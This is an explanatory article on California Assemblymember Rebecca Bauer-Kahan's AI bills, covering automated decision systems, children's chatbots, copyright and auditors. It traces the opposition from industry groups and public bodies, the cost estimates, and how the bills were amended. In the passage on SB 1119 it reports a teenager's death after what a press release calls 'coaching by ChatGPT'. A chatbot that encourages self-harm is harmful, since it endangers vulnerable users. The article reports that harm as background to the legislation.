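# Criticisms of Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's AI legislation and her replies

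## The bills and the people who opposed them

Rebecca Bauer-Kahan is a Democratic member of the California State Assembly, the legislature's lower house. She has represented a district in the East Bay, near San Francisco, since 2018. Before that she was an environmental attorney and law professor, according to the biography in *A Victory for Children*, from the Office of Senator Steve Padilla. She chairs the Assembly's Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, which hears many of the state's AI bills.

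Bauer-Kahan has written or co-written at least eight bills on AI since 2023. Three were successive attempts to pass one law on software that helps make decisions about people. Three others concerned chatbots and children, one dealt with copyright, and one with the auditors who check AI systems. Two of the eight are now law. Business groups opposed most of them, and some civil-liberties and open-internet groups joined them in opposing the copyright bill.

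### Automated decisions, 2023 to 2026

An automated decision system (ADS) is software that produces a score, ranking or recommendation used to make, or help make, a decision about a person. *Legislation to be Introduced to Protect Californians from AI-Driven Discrimination*, released by Bauer-Kahan's office shortly before she introduced her 2025 bill, explains why she wanted a law. One of its examples is a hospital algorithm that used past health spending to estimate medical need. Black patients often spend less on care, so the algorithm rated them healthier than equally sick white patients and kept them from getting extra care. Another is an Arkansas program that set hours of home care for disabled residents. It cut some people's hours drastically, and a lawsuit later traced inappropriate cuts to errors in how the program assessed certain disabilities.

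All three bills put duties on developers, which build the system, and deployers, which use it on people. An employer that screens job applicants with bought-in software is a deployer, and the software's maker is the developer. The duties apply when the system helps make a consequential decision, meaning one with a serious effect on someone's life, such as a decision about hiring, housing, credit or health care. Each bill has its own list of these decisions.

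Bauer-Kahan's first attempt was AB 331, in 2023. It would have banned algorithmic discrimination and required developers and deployers to assess the impact of their tools. Deployers would also have had to tell people when a tool was helping to make a decision about them and, if feasible, offer an alternative to the tool. Capitol Weekly's *AB 331, a lesson for future regulation of automated decision tools* explains that the ban came with a private right of action, which would have let people harmed by a violation sue without waiting for a public prosecutor.

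*Automated decision tools* (2023), the official analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, calls AB 331 "author-sponsored". A California bill's sponsor is usually an organisation that proposes the bill and campaigns for it, but Bauer-Kahan sponsored this one herself. The bill passed two committees before reaching the Assembly Appropriations Committee, which reviews what bills will cost the state. That committee puts expensive bills on a "suspense file" and decides on them in a batch. Any bill it "holds under submission" goes no further. It held AB 331 on 18 May 2023, and the bill formally lapsed the following January, according to FastDemocracy's *AB 331*.

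She tried again in 2024 with AB 2930. Developers and deployers would have had to assess a system before its first use and every year afterwards, and to stop supplying or using one that carried a reasonable risk of discrimination until they had reduced the risk. This time the state's Civil Rights Department would have enforced the rules. According to Plural Policy's *AB 2930*, the department would have had to give 45 days' notice and a chance to fix the problem before seeking a court order, and the penalty of $25,000 per violation would have applied only where discrimination was involved. Amendments in August limited the bill to employment, which Bloomberg Government's *California AI Anti-Discrimination Bill Pared to Employment Acts* (2024) attributes to an attempt to reduce costs. On 31 August, about 15 minutes before the legislature adjourned, the bill went to the inactive file, which holds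 bills that have reached the floor but are not going to a vote. Bloomberg Law's *AI Anti-Discrimination Job Bill Dropped by California Lawmakers* (2024) reports that her efforts had already helped inspire Colorado's law on AI bias, the first of its kind in the country.

AB 2930 ran out of time in the second year of one of the California legislature's two-year sessions. A bill that stalls in the first year, known as a two-year bill, can return in the second. If it has not passed both houses by the end of August in the second year, it fails, and its author has to reintroduce it under a new number.

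AB 1018 was introduced in February 2025, with a full session ahead of it, and again covered much more than employment. According to *Strong Bill Protecting Consumers from Harms of Automated Decision Systems* (2025) by EPIC, a privacy advocacy group that supported the bill, companies would have had to test their systems, tell people that an ADS would help make an important decision about them, and explain the decision afterwards. On 13 September 2025, while the bill was waiting for a Senate vote, Senator Wiener asked for it to be moved to the inactive file. Bauer-Kahan said in her office's *1018 Legislative Update* (2025) that "this pause reflects our commitment to getting this critical legislation right" and mentioned productive conversations with the governor's office.

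AB 1018 left the inactive file on 21 August 2026 with amendments, and the Senate amended it again a week later. By 30 August it was ready for a final vote. The action history in FastDemocracy's *Automated decision systems* ends there. The California Hospital Association's page *AB 1018 (Bauer-Kahan, D-San Ramon)* reports that the bill missed the end-of-session deadline and is dead. The association had opposed it as part of a coalition.

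The full Senate never voted on any Bauer-Kahan bill on automated decisions. No senator had to go on record against AB 2930 or AB 1018 on the floor, so it is hard to say which objection, if any, was decisive.

### Chatbots, copyright and auditors

AB 1064, the Leading Ethical AI Development (LEAD) for Kids Act, was Bauer-Kahan's 2025 bill on companion chatbots, which simulate a lasting humanlike relationship with the user. Companies could have offered them to children only if the chatbots were "not foreseeably capable" of listed harms, such as encouraging self-harm or engaging in sexual exchanges. Senator Steve Padilla had a milder bill in the legislature at the same time, SB 243, which focused on disclosure and protocols for users who talk about suicide. *Inside the Lobbying Frenzy Over California's AI Companion Bills* (Lima-Strong, 2025) reports that each lawmaker voted for the other's bill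 and that both would have welcomed the governor signing both bills.

A California governor can sign a bill, veto it, or let it become law by taking no action before the deadline, as Zweifel-Keegan notes in *A view from DC*. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 243 and vetoed AB 1064 on 13 October 2025. AB 1064 had passed both houses with more than the two-thirds needed to override a veto, which is 54 votes in the Assembly and 27 in the Senate. But FastDemocracy's *Leading Ethical AI Development (LEAD) for Kids Act* lists no override vote, and the Assembly struck the bill from its file in January 2026.

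For 2026 the rivals worked together. Bauer-Kahan, Padilla and Assemblymember Buffy Wicks, who chairs Assembly Appropriations, ran a pair of bills, one in each house. For the Assembly bill, GovBuddy's *AB 2023* lists Wicks and Bauer-Kahan as authors and Padilla as principal coauthor. Padilla carried the Senate bill, SB 1119, and GovBuddy's *SB 1119* lists Bauer-Kahan and Wicks among eight coauthors. The press release from Padilla's office calls all three "authors". The chatbot law is formally Padilla's bill, with Bauer-Kahan as a coauthor, but it is fair to count it as partly hers because they campaigned for it together and it draws on AB 1064.

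On 30 August 2026 Padilla asked for AB 2023 to be moved to the inactive file, presumably because its companion bill, SB 1119, would make it unnecessary. Newsom signed SB 1119 on 10 September. The law is named Adam's Law after Adam Raine, a California teenager who died in 2025 after what the release describes as "coaching by ChatGPT". It includes a private right of action, which lets a child who suffers actual harm, or a parent acting for the child, sue the company.

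The copyright bill, AB 412, would have made developers of generative AI tell copyright owners, on request, whether their works had been used in a model. A bill's author usually accepts committee amendments in return for support, and at one hearing Bauer-Kahan said she was accepting amendments "which significantly narrow the bill", according to a transcript published by CalMatters. The Assembly had passed the bill in May 2025 with 18 members not voting, according to LegiScan's *CA AB412*. It became a two-year bill and got through two Senate policy committees in June 2026. Like AB 331, it was then held in committee, in this case by Senate Appropriations on 13 August, as CalMatters' *AB 412* records.

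AB 1405, her quietest success, requires a state agency to set up a public registry of AI auditors by 1 January 2029. From that date, only registered auditors may sell or carry out the audits it covers. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405*, the bill became law on 9 September 2026, the day before Newsom signed the chatbot bill.

The table puts the bills in order, with votes in favour first. LegiScan's *CA AB2023* supplies the vote on that bill.

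| Bill | Her role | Floor votes | How it ended | Record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AB 331 (2023), automated decisions | Author | None | Assembly Appropriations held it, 18 May 2023 | FastDemocracy |
| AB 2930 (2024), automated decisions | Author | Assembly 50–14 | Senate inactive file, 31 August 2024 | Plural Policy |
| AB 1018 (2025–26), automated decisions | Author | Assembly 50–16 | No Senate vote by the August 2026 deadline | FastDemocracy |
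| AB 1064 (2025), chatbots | Author | Assembly 59–12, Senate 31–6, Assembly again 60–8 | Newsom vetoed it, 13 October 2025 | FastDemocracy |
| AB 412 (2025–26), copyright | Author | Assembly 45–16 | Senate Appropriations held it, 13 August 2026 | LegiScan, CalMatters |
| AB 2023 (2026), chatbots | Author, with Wicks | Assembly 66–8 | Senate inactive file, 30 August 2026 | LegiScan |
| SB 1119 (2026), chatbots | Coauthor | Senate 39–0, Assembly 64–4 | Law, 10 September 2026 | Office of Senator Steve Padilla, GovBuddy |
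| AB 1405 (2025–26), auditors | Author | Passed both houses | Law, 9 September 2026 | CalMatters |

### The opponents

Several organisations appear repeatedly. The California Chamber of Commerce (CalChamber) represents business in general and often writes the letter that other associations sign. StateScoop describes TechNet as a network of technology chief executives. The Computer and Communications Industry Association (CCIA) is a trade body for technology companies. The Chamber of Progress is another industry group, whose funders include Google, Apple and Amazon, according to Lima-Strong. Together, TechNet, CCIA and the Chamber of Progress represent many of Silicon Valley's biggest firms.

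The American Innovators Network is a newer coalition of AI startups and entrepreneurs, led by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and the startup incubator Y Combinator. Its advertisements ask legislators to "stand with Little Tech". Both leaders invest in startups, so they have a real interest in what a bill costs a small firm, but they are not small themselves.

These groups do not always want the same thing. Several of them first opposed both chatbot bills of 2025, won concessions on SB 243, and then presented it as the sensible alternative to AB 1064. The Chamber of Progress's chief executive, Adam Kovacevich, called SB 243 "practical, targeted, and workable". TechNet still had concerns about both bills, and the American Innovators Network asked Newsom to veto both. The tone had softened further by April 2026, when CalChamber's letter *SB 1119 (Padilla) Companion Chatbots* (2026)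 took the position "oppose unless amended" and called the bill "an important step in the right direction".

AB 412 also drew opposition from groups that were not defending industry profits, including Public Knowledge, Creative Commons, Library Futures and the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital civil-liberties group. In EFF's letter, Alajaji (2026) argued that copyright owners already have strong tools in federal court, and thanked Bauer-Kahan and her staff for their "ongoing discussions". Knowing who funds an objection shows who expects to bear a bill's costs, but it doesn't settle whether the objection is right.

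### The supporters, and the money on both sides

By 2025, Bauer-Kahan also had organised support. The analysis of AB 1018, *Automated decision systems* (2025), by the Office of Senate Floor Analyses, lists two sponsors: Service Employees International Union (SEIU) California, which represents more than 750,000 workers, and TechEquity Action, which campaigns on how technology affects workers and tenants. EPIC and 47 other organisations signed a letter of support. Common Sense Media, a children's media advocacy group, sponsored AB 1064 and later backed both chatbot bills of 2026. The Writers Guild of America West co-sponsored AB 412, and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA supported it. Like the trade associations that opposed the bills, the unions represented members with a stake in the outcome.

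The best figures on spending come from Lima-Strong, who went through state disclosure filings for the first half of 2025. The Chamber of Progress and TechNet each reported nearly $200,000 of lobbying in California, CCIA $60,000 and the American Innovators Network $40,000. Among supporters of AB 1064, Common Sense Media reported a little over $94,000 and Tech Oversight California $1,500. (Tech Oversight's parent organisation receives money from the Omidyar Network, which also funds Tech Policy Press, the outlet that published the figures.)

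That is about five to one in favor of the industry groups, but the ratio is only a rough guide. All four industry groups were also lobbying on SB 243 and numerous other technology bills, and Common Sense Media's total also covers more than one bill, so the totals don't show how much either side spent on AB 1064 alone. They stop at the end of June, before the busiest weeks of the session, and leave out CalChamber, SEIU California and anything that individual companies spent on their own lobbyists.

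Over about three months in mid-2025, the American Innovators Network spent more than $50,000 on over 90 digital advertisements about California politics. It used more than two dozen of them to attack AB 1064, saying the bill would "hurt classrooms", and dozens more to attack another of Bauer-Kahan's AI bills. TechNet spent roughly $10,000 on over a dozen advertisements against AB 1064. Lima-Strong gives no advertising figures for the bill's supporters.

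After the veto, Common Sense Media blamed a "relentless multimillion-dollar pressure campaign" in *Big Tech Lobby Kills Critical Kids' AI Safety Legislation* (2025). The lobbying and advertising spending described above totals a little over half a million dollars, much of it for other bills. The charge could still be true once the summer's lobbying and the companies' own spending are counted, but these figures don't establish it.

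Bauer-Kahan's own complaint was narrower. She told Lima-Strong in September 2025 that she had "never had an entity hire new lobbyists to come on at the last minute" to fight her. The article does not name the entity, and the filings for July to September, which would show a late hire, were not yet public.

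## Are the rules on automated decisions too vague and too broad?

Business groups complained mainly that AB 1018 covered far too much software, in terms too vague for a firm to tell whether the bill applied to it. Breadth and vagueness are separate faults, since a clear rule can still be too broad. AB 1018 had some of both, and the amendments did more to reduce the breadth than the vagueness.

### The wording in dispute

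AB 1018, whose successive texts CalMatters reproduces, defines an automated decision system as software derived from machine learning, statistical modelling, data analytics or AI that issues "simplified output", such as a score, classification or recommendation. The software must also be "designed or used to assist or replace human discretionary decisionmaking" and materially affect people. The bill explicitly excludes some software, including spam filters, firewalls, antivirus programs, calculators and databases.

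For most of its history, the bill defined a consequential decision as one that "materially impacts the cost, terms, quality, or accessibility" of something on a list. In mid-2025 the list had 16 headings, including employment, housing, health care, elections, mediation and internet access. The employment heading alone covered hiring, firing, pay, hours, work schedules and the assignment of tasks.

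In the spring of 2025, the bill's duties applied to a "covered ADS", meaning any ADS designed or used to "make or facilitate" a consequential decision, but the bill never defined "facilitate". AB 2930, the 2024 bill, had covered a tool only if it was a "substantial factor" in the decision, meaning an element "capable of altering the outcome". In its April 2025 analysis, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection called the new wording more straightforward. But the new wording replaced a defined test with an undefined verb, which made the complaint about vagueness stronger than it had been in 2024.

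### The Chamber of Commerce's argument

In a June 2025 letter to senators, CalChamber's *AB 1018 (Bauer-Kahan) Automated Decision Systems* (2025), the business coalition wanted the law to cover only high-risk tools, which it defined as those that "fully replace human decision-making" and leave nobody able to change the outcome. It also wanted to limit the law to decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. AB 1018 instead covered tools that "facilitate" a decision or "assist" the person making it. Almost any program that gives someone information before a decision assists them in some way, so the coalition concluded that the bill would cover ordinary business software.

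The letter gave examples:

- company web pages for job seekers, and searches for jobs or résumés
- a program that tells a business whether it is ready to expand and needs more staff
- a calendar that shows whether a firm can offer someone an interview by a certain date
- a system that routes callers to the right department of a medical centre
- software that randomises patients in a clinical trial
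- a climate model that suggests policies for cutting emissions

Some of these examples are stronger than others. A calendar showing a free slot doesn't issue a score, classification or recommendation in any ordinary sense, and a climate model has little to do with anyone's job or housing. Call routing is harder to dismiss, because software that classifies callers can affect how soon they see a doctor, and the June 2025 wording didn't clearly exclude it. The bill could also plausibly have covered the expansion program, because it recommends hiring.

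Bauer-Kahan's own committee conceded part of the point, writing in its analysis that the definitions are "broad and arguably encompass technologies that pose little threat of discrimination". The committee's staff saw a case for covering too much rather than too little, but they wanted more talks with stakeholders about scope.

### Why the bill reached tools that only assist

In her statement in the committee analyses, Bauer-Kahan argued that an automated decision system's role in a decision is "hidden from consumers", and that consumers should know how these systems are used in "life altering decisions". Her statement doesn't discuss the word "facilitate". The best argument for including that word comes from the examples in the analyses, which show how a score can determine a decision that a human formally makes.

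One of them concerns a tool that Toronto used in 2022 to predict when bacteria made the water at its beaches unsafe for swimming. On 64 percent of the days when the water was unsafe, the beaches stayed open because of the tool's errors. Officials never overrode the tool, but they were free to do so on any day, so it would not have been high-risk under the coalition's test. A company could also have easily escaped the law under that test by having an employee approve each result.

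The phrase "assist or replace" predates Bauer-Kahan's bill. A 2023 law that requires the state to list its own high-risk systems already used it, including in its definition of "high-risk". According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's July 2025 analysis, two other bills on automated decisions that year shared the same basic definition. The legislature had therefore already treated some tools that merely assist people as high-risk. But the 2023 law also requires a "legal or similarly significant effect", the limit the coalition wanted and AB 1018 lacked. A loose definition also does less harm in a law that produces an inventory than in one that carries penalties.

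Three cases show where the two approaches part.

Suppose a recruiter receives 500 applications, has software rank them, and reads the top 20. Under the coalition's test, the software is low-risk because the recruiter chooses whom to interview. But the ranking alone determines the outcome for the 480 applicants whose résumés the recruiter never reads. The Senate committee's analysis quotes a person familiar with Amazon's experimental hiring tool, who said the company wanted an engine that would take 100 résumés and "spit out the top five, and we'll hire those". By 2015, Amazon had found that the tool, trained on ten years of résumés mostly from men, did not rate candidates for technical jobs in a gender-neutral way.

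The coalition had a reasonable worry about keyword searches by staffing agencies. These searches can turn up thousands of résumés, which a recruiter then narrows down. CalChamber's August 2025 letter warned that employers might have to send notices to people who had never applied for the job. Requiring those notices would be odd, but that is a weak argument against telling actual applicants that software ranked them.

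By August 2026 the bill no longer required deployers to send an explanation after the decision when the system sorted résumés by "bona fide occupational qualifications", a phrase the bill did not define. In employment law it usually refers to the rare cases in which an employer may lawfully choose workers by a trait such as sex or age, which is probably not what the drafters meant.

Tenant-screening companies gather criminal records, eviction filings and debts, then give the landlord a score or a yes-or-no recommendation. According to a footnote in the Assembly committee's analysis, the bill did not cover merely compiling such information. It did generally cover turning the information into a score or recommendation, because the landlord has then outsourced the judgement. This is the best example in favour of the wider wording, because a landlord who rejects everyone below a cut-off makes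 each decision only in a formal sense, yet the coalition's test would not cover the score. The bill's own line was also a little arbitrary. Using an ordinary consumer credit score created no duty by itself, so a landlord with a credit-score cut-off could have stayed outside the law.

The bill excluded spam filters by name from the start, as the 2023 law does. A spam filter can affect someone's prospects by discarding a job application, but neither side wanted to regulate it. Naming exclusions gives certainty only for the software that drafters think of. The owner of a call-routing system would have had to interpret the definitions without being sure whether the bill covered it.

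### Courts and state agencies

The bill's definition of a deployer included state and local agencies, so public bodies had their own reasons to object. The Judicial Council of California, which sets policy for the state's courts, made the most detailed objection. In its letter of 19 August 2025, *AB 1018 (Bauer-Kahan), as amended July 17, 2025*, the council called the bill "overly broad and ambiguous" and asked the legislature to exempt the tools that courts use.

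Some of those tools estimate the risk of releasing a defendant before trial. Others, known as SARATSO, assess sex offenders, and state law requires courts to consider their recommendations in several decisions. The council also runs MyCitations, an online service where drivers who can't afford a traffic fine can ask for a reduction.

The council argued that other laws already check the most sensitive of these tools. A 2019 law requires each pretrial tool to be validated at least every three years and requires yearly reports on the tools, including their accuracy by gender, race and ethnicity. The tools' developers are nonprofits, universities and government bodies. The council said they had neither the money nor the motive to meet new duties, so courts could lose the tools, including some that the law requires them to use. It also expected compliance to cost hundreds of millions of dollars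 a year.

The point about existing checks is good, but it supports a narrower exemption than the council requested. The Assembly committee's analysis treats bail and sentencing as a leading example of what can go wrong. It cites a 2016 ProPublica study of COMPAS, a commercial tool used in Broward County, Florida, to score defendants' risk of reoffending. The study found that Black defendants were far more likely than white defendants to get a wrongly high score. Exempting every court tool would have excluded from the bill some of the decisions in which errors do the most harm.

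Other agencies questioned the bill's scope when estimating their costs, as the Office of Senate Floor Analyses recorded in September 2025. The State Water Board called the definition of an automated decision system (ADS) "vague, ambiguous" and thought it could include Excel workbooks. The Department of Finance thought the bill might apply to a pilot that used generative AI to help analyse legislation. The prisons department reported that it used nothing it considered an ADS, then listed several tools that the bill might cover, including COMPAS.

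Agencies preparing a cost estimate have some reason to read a bill broadly, but the prisons department's answer is still informative. COMPAS produces risk scores, so it looks like an ADS on any reading. It was less clear whether the department used it for a listed decision, because the criminal justice heading covered only pretrial release, sentencing and alternatives to incarceration.

### What the 2025 amendments changed

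The July 2025 amendments mostly reduced the bill's duties and left its scope unchanged. One exception was that developers subject to the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, a federal law on financial privacy, no longer had to meet the developer duties for tools used in financial services. A group of lenders that included the California Credit Union League had asked for an exemption from the whole bill. The CalChamber coalition's August letter acknowledged some of the July changes but repeated its argument about scope almost word for word, including the points about calendars and call routing.

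The amendments of 5 September 2025 did more to address that argument. They required a covered ADS to "profile" a person, which meant taking in personal information about them and producing an output that evaluates them or predicts something about them. This excluded most of the coalition's examples. A climate model doesn't profile anyone, nor does a program that advises a business to expand, and randomising patients doesn't involve evaluating them. A call router would probably be excluded too, unless it scored the callers.

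The same amendments excluded generative AI that was not intended or advertised for consequential decisions, which should have reassured the Department of Finance. They also added spreadsheets to the software excluded by name, which addressed the Water Board's concern. But people can build a scoring formula in a spreadsheet, and under a literal reading of the bill, that formula would have been exempt.

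The bill gained further exemptions for particular uses in September. In July it had exempted only cybersecurity tools and aircraft systems. By the following August it also exempted systems whose sole purpose was national security work for federal agencies, detecting payment fraud, advertising or physical security.

After the September changes, the Judicial Council still asked senators, in its *Senate Floor Alert* (2025), to vote no unless the bill excluded the judicial branch and its developers. CalMatters (2025) reported that the bill still had more than 70 opponents when Bauer-Kahan paused it that month.

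### What the August 2026 amendments changed

When the bill came back on 21 August 2026, it was much narrower. It dropped nine of the 16 headings: utilities, family planning and child protection, criminal justice, legal services, arbitration, mediation, elections, public accommodations, and internet access. The education heading no longer covered proctoring, evaluation or the detection of cheating. The government heading still covered access to benefits and services, but not the assignment of penalties.

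These cuts gave the Judicial Council most of what it wanted without exempting courts by name. The bill no longer covered pretrial and sentencing tools, because the decisions they inform were not on its list. It probably didn't cover MyCitations either, although someone could argue that a reduced fine is a government benefit. Courts would still have counted as deployers if they used software to hire staff. The cuts were a real concession by Bauer-Kahan, whose own statement had named sentencing and probation among the uses that concerned her.

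Hospitals, insurers and others regulated under HIPAA, the federal health privacy law, also gained an exemption from most of the bill. They still had to give notice before a decision, and the full rules applied to their employment decisions and to patients' eligibility for financial help. The bill exempted medical devices overseen by the Food and Drug Administration as well. Health care stayed on the list of consequential decisions, but a hospital using a tool like the algorithm that underrated Black patients' needs, an example in the Assembly committee's analysis, would have had to do little more than give notice. The California Hospital Association mentions the HIPAA exemption on its page about the bill but still lists its position as opposed.

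The other large change was the adverse outcome standard. Deployers now owed people an explanation, and a chance to correct errors or appeal, only if the decision went against them. Adverse outcomes included a denial, a termination or a material reduction in access to an opportunity or service, as well as a price or other terms so much worse than those offered to similar people that they could effectively shut someone out. The standard also addressed the objection about trivial uses, because although the bill still covered the same systems, routine decisions that harmed nobody triggered far fewer duties.

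Opponents disagreed about how much this helped. The Orange County Business Council (OCBC), in *Automated decision systems legislation reactivated* (2026), called the standard the most significant amendment and agreed that the bill was now more targeted. It remained opposed because the bill would still create a separate state system of compliance and liability. Better definitions could not have resolved that objection, because it applies to having the law at all.

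CCIA's *Floor Alert* was more critical. It said the bill "still fails to address Industry's #1 concern", that the law should cover only high-risk tools that replace humans. It also complained that the bill did not leave enforcement to the attorney general alone or allow 60 days to fix violations. The text of 28 August does both, so the alert probably responded to the version of 21 August.

The final text, dated 28 August, narrowed the scope again in places. A consequential decision now had to be "made about a natural person" and relate to the provision of something on the list, or to that person's access to, eligibility for, selection for or compensation for it. This put the expansion program and the climate model even further outside the bill. But the text also replaced "materially impacts" with the broader "relates to". New exemptions covered laboratory tests, drug manufacturing, spam and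 robocall filtering, and checks against money laundering and fraud, provided that the system was not assessing credit risk.

The final text kept both "assist or replace" and "make or facilitate", so CCIA's first concern remained. The bill still covered résumé rankings and tenant-screening scores, as Bauer-Kahan had intended. By this stage, both sides understood that it covered tools that assist decisions, and they disagreed mostly about whether it should.

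Some of the bill's wording also remained vague. It still didn't define "facilitate." It defined a covered ADS as one used to "profile" a person, and "profile" as using a covered ADS in a certain way, which is circular. The exemption for financial developers cited a paragraph that no longer existed after the renumbering. A court could probably have worked out what these provisions meant, but nobody had fixed them by the time the bill was ready for its final vote.

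## Compliance costs and the effect on startups

Opponents objected to the cost of complying with AB 1018, apart from any uncertainty about how it applied. CalChamber's coalition and CCIA both called the bill a "cost driver" in the headings of their letters. In August 2026 Bauer-Kahan removed the most expensive duties and met several of the opponents' other demands, but most of these groups still opposed the bill, and it failed.

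### Who would have paid for what

The September 2025 text made developers pay for testing. A developer had to document how accurate and reliable it expected the system to be for each use it approved, and whether the system would deliberately treat people differently based on a protected characteristic such as race or sex. It also had to document whether the system was reasonably likely to affect some groups differently and, if so, whether the developer had considered alternatives. Developers had to complete this impact assessment before releasing a new system, or before 2027 for an existing one, and repeat it every year. From 2030, they also had to hire an independent auditor to check their compliance. A developer that missed a deadline couldn't supply the system until it had finished the work.

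Deployers paid for dealing with the people affected. A public agency that built its own system would have had both sets of costs. The table compares that text with the final one, using the versions CalMatters reproduces.

| Duty | Who would have paid | September 2025 | 28 August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impact assessment | Developer | Before release, then yearly | None |
| Outside audit | Developer | From 2030 | None |
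| Notice before a decision | Deployer | Required | Required, but shorter |
| Explanation afterwards | Deployer | Within 5 days of any decision | Within 30 days of an adverse outcome |
| Chance to correct data and appeal | Deployer | After any decision | After an adverse outcome, if the deployer has more than 25 employees |
| Record-keeping | Both | While the system is in use, plus five years | The same |

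By the end, the bill required developers to give their customers little more than instructions and technical information. According to the Senate's floor analysis, the final amendments also removed state agencies from the bill but left counties and cities in.

### The estimates from public bodies

The letters from CCIA and from SHRM (2025), an association of human resources professionals, list costs to businesses but give no dollar amounts. Most of the dollar figures come from public bodies, whose estimates the Senate Appropriations Committee collected in 2025. The floor analysis on CalMatters gives these estimates and the assumptions behind them.

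| Body | Estimate | Assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Local agencies | Possibly hundreds of millions of dollars a year in total | Counties review all their systems and pay for audits, training, notices and appeals |
| State agencies | Possibly hundreds of millions a year in total | Each meets notice, opt-out, correction, appeal and audit duties |
| Judicial Council | Likely hundreds of millions a year | Courts could lose their pretrial tools |
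| UC Health (University of California hospitals) | $42 million once, then about $24 million a year | Audits, administration, training and changes to systems |
| Health and Human Services | Low millions to low tens of millions a year | Growing use across 12 departments, with an appeal process in all cases |
| State Water Board | Millions a year | Excel workbooks could count as covered systems |
| State Controller | About $1.4 million a year for two years, then $761,000 | Seven temporary staff, then four permanent ones |
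| Department of Justice | $2.5 million or less | Three teams of three staff, plus $250,000 each for experts |
| Civil Rights Department | $2.2 million in the first year, then $2.1 million | Eight staff and an outside consultant |
| Labor Commissioner | Possibly millions a year | Depends on the number of cases |

The total for state agencies probably includes some of the other figures, so adding them all together would count some costs twice. The largest figures are also the vaguest. The analysis describes the local and court costs as "unknown, potentially significant" before mentioning hundreds of millions of dollars. The state total still included the cost of a right to opt out of automated decisions, which Bauer-Kahan had deleted in July.

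The estimates were even more out of date a year later, when the floor analysis of 30 August 2026 repeated them almost word for word, including the audit costs and the Controller's budget for 2025–26. By then the bill required no audits and no longer covered state agencies, so senators had no estimate of what the final text would cost.

Bauer-Kahan said in August 2025 that the cost estimates surprised her, because CalMatters had reported that the state made little use of automated decisions. LAist's *Why California backed off again from ambitious AI regulation* adds that the Department of Technology had concluded in May that no state agency used a high-risk system. The article notes historical evidence to the contrary, so the state's inventory may have been wrong. But agencies couldn't easily claim to have no such systems and also expect to spend hundreds of millions of dollars regulating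 them. Her reply is fair for state agencies, but it doesn't cover county governments, which the inventory left out.

Inioluwa Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at UC Berkeley who has audited algorithms for discrimination, supported the bill's disclosure rules but questioned whether state agencies had the resources to enforce them. The final text gave enforcement only to the attorney general, whose department had budgeted for three lawyers.

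### What businesses feared

The California Chamber of Commerce objected most strongly to the audits. In an August 2025 letter, its coalition argued that developers would have to do the work "twice over", once for the assessment and once for the auditor. It thought very few companies, perhaps only one, could do the audits, so they could charge what they liked. That concern was reasonable in 2025, but less so for a duty that would start in 2030. The coalition also mentioned that many businesses already carry out impact assessments. For those firms, the assessments themselves would have added less cost.

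Critics had a stronger case against the bill's penalties. A court could impose up to $25,000 per violation, even if nobody suffered harm, and the bill didn't specify what counted as one violation. If an employer failed to send a required notice to 1,000 applicants, the maximum could be $25,000 or $25 million, depending on whether each applicant counted separately. By comparison, California's main privacy law sets a maximum of $2,500 per violation, or $7,500 if the violation is intentional. Under the September 2025 amendments, courts could consider how severe the misconduct was, whether it was wilful and what the defendant could afford. This made a $25 million penalty unlikely in practice, but the final text still didn't define a violation.

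### The revenue estimate against AB 1064

The largest figures came from the debate over AB 1064, Bauer-Kahan's 2025 chatbot bill. CCIA's *AB 1064 (Bauer-Kahan) Leading Ethical AI Development (LEAD) for Kids* (2025), a letter asking Newsom to veto the bill, warned that the state could lose between $2.7 billion and $40 billion a year in tax revenue by the end of the decade. CalChamber, TechNet and two other groups joined the letter.

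The calculation starts from forecasts that AI will add between 1% and about 15% to GDP. CCIA assumed that tax revenue rises in proportion to GDP, and put California's revenue in 2024 at about $266 billion:

- 1% of $266 billion is $2.66 billion
- 15% of $266 billion is $39.9 billion

These sums are right, but they give the tax on the entire economic gain from AI. California would lose that much only if it missed out on nearly all of the gain, so CCIA assumed, as a worst case, that the bill would "effectively" ban most practical uses of AI in the state. It is hard to see how the bill could have done that. AB 1064 restricted companion chatbots offered to children. Even if its definition accidentally covered most chatbots, as CCIA argued, it would not have stopped an adult from using AI to write code or a factory from using it to inspect parts.

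In its second, more modest scenario, AI firms would move 2,000 jobs, each paying $200,000 a year, out of California. The state would lose tax on $400 million of pay, or $29 million a year at an effective rate of 7.25%. CCIA added up to $15 million in lost capital gains tax, for a total of "up to about $44 million", which it then described as a floor. It also multiplied the total by ten for a scenario in which 20,000 jobs leave.

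Moving jobs out of California would not have exempted a company from AB 1064, because the bill's duties depended on who could use the chatbot. A company that moved its engineers to Texas would still have had to follow the rules for children in California unless it stopped offering them the product, which it could do without moving anyone. A firm might still leave because it disliked the state's general approach to regulation, or cut jobs because it lost customers, but CCIA did not make either argument or explain where the figure of 2,000 came from. Andreessen Horowitz complained that AB 1018 imposed costs "well beyond" California's borders, as LAist reported. If that bill applied to companies wherever they were, they could not have avoided it by moving either.

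The state Justice Department expected AB 1064 to cost it $500,000 or less. That estimate covers only the department's own work, so it doesn't refute CCIA's forecast, but it at least concerns a cost the bill would have directly caused.

### The pause in 2025 and the failure in 2026

Bauer-Kahan paused AB 1018 in September 2025 for talks with the governor's office and other stakeholders, but said the pause was "not a retreat", according to her office. Samantha Gordon of TechEquity, one of the bill's sponsors, told CalMatters that more lobbyists were trying to kill the bill that week than she had seen for any other AI bill. She thought it could have passed, but said its supporters had chosen to work with the governor. Bloomberg Law's *California AI Anti-Discrimination Bill Derailed by Tech Industry* (2025) attributed the pause more to the industry's concerns. These accounts are compatible, since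 a bill's opponents are in a strong position when the governor might veto it.

The amendments of 21 August 2026 removed the assessments and audits, and extended the deadline for explanations from five days to 30. They saved developers a great deal of money but gave up the bill's main purpose. In 2025 her office had described AB 1018 as a bill to make companies test their systems for bias. In her statement in the 2026 floor analyses, Bauer-Kahan no longer mentioned developers' evaluations and relied more on people's right to know how a system had affected them. SEIU California, a sponsor until that week, appeared only as a supporter in the analysis of 30 August, which doesn't explain the change.

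On 28 August Bauer-Kahan met CCIA's demands on enforcement, although firms would have had 60 days to fix violations only until 2030, and not if they knew they were breaking the law or had already received a notice. CCIA also wanted the bill limited to larger businesses. Bauer-Kahan exempted deployers with 25 or fewer employees from the correction and appeal duties but still required them to send notices. CalChamber had asked for a complete exemption for businesses with up to 100 employees.

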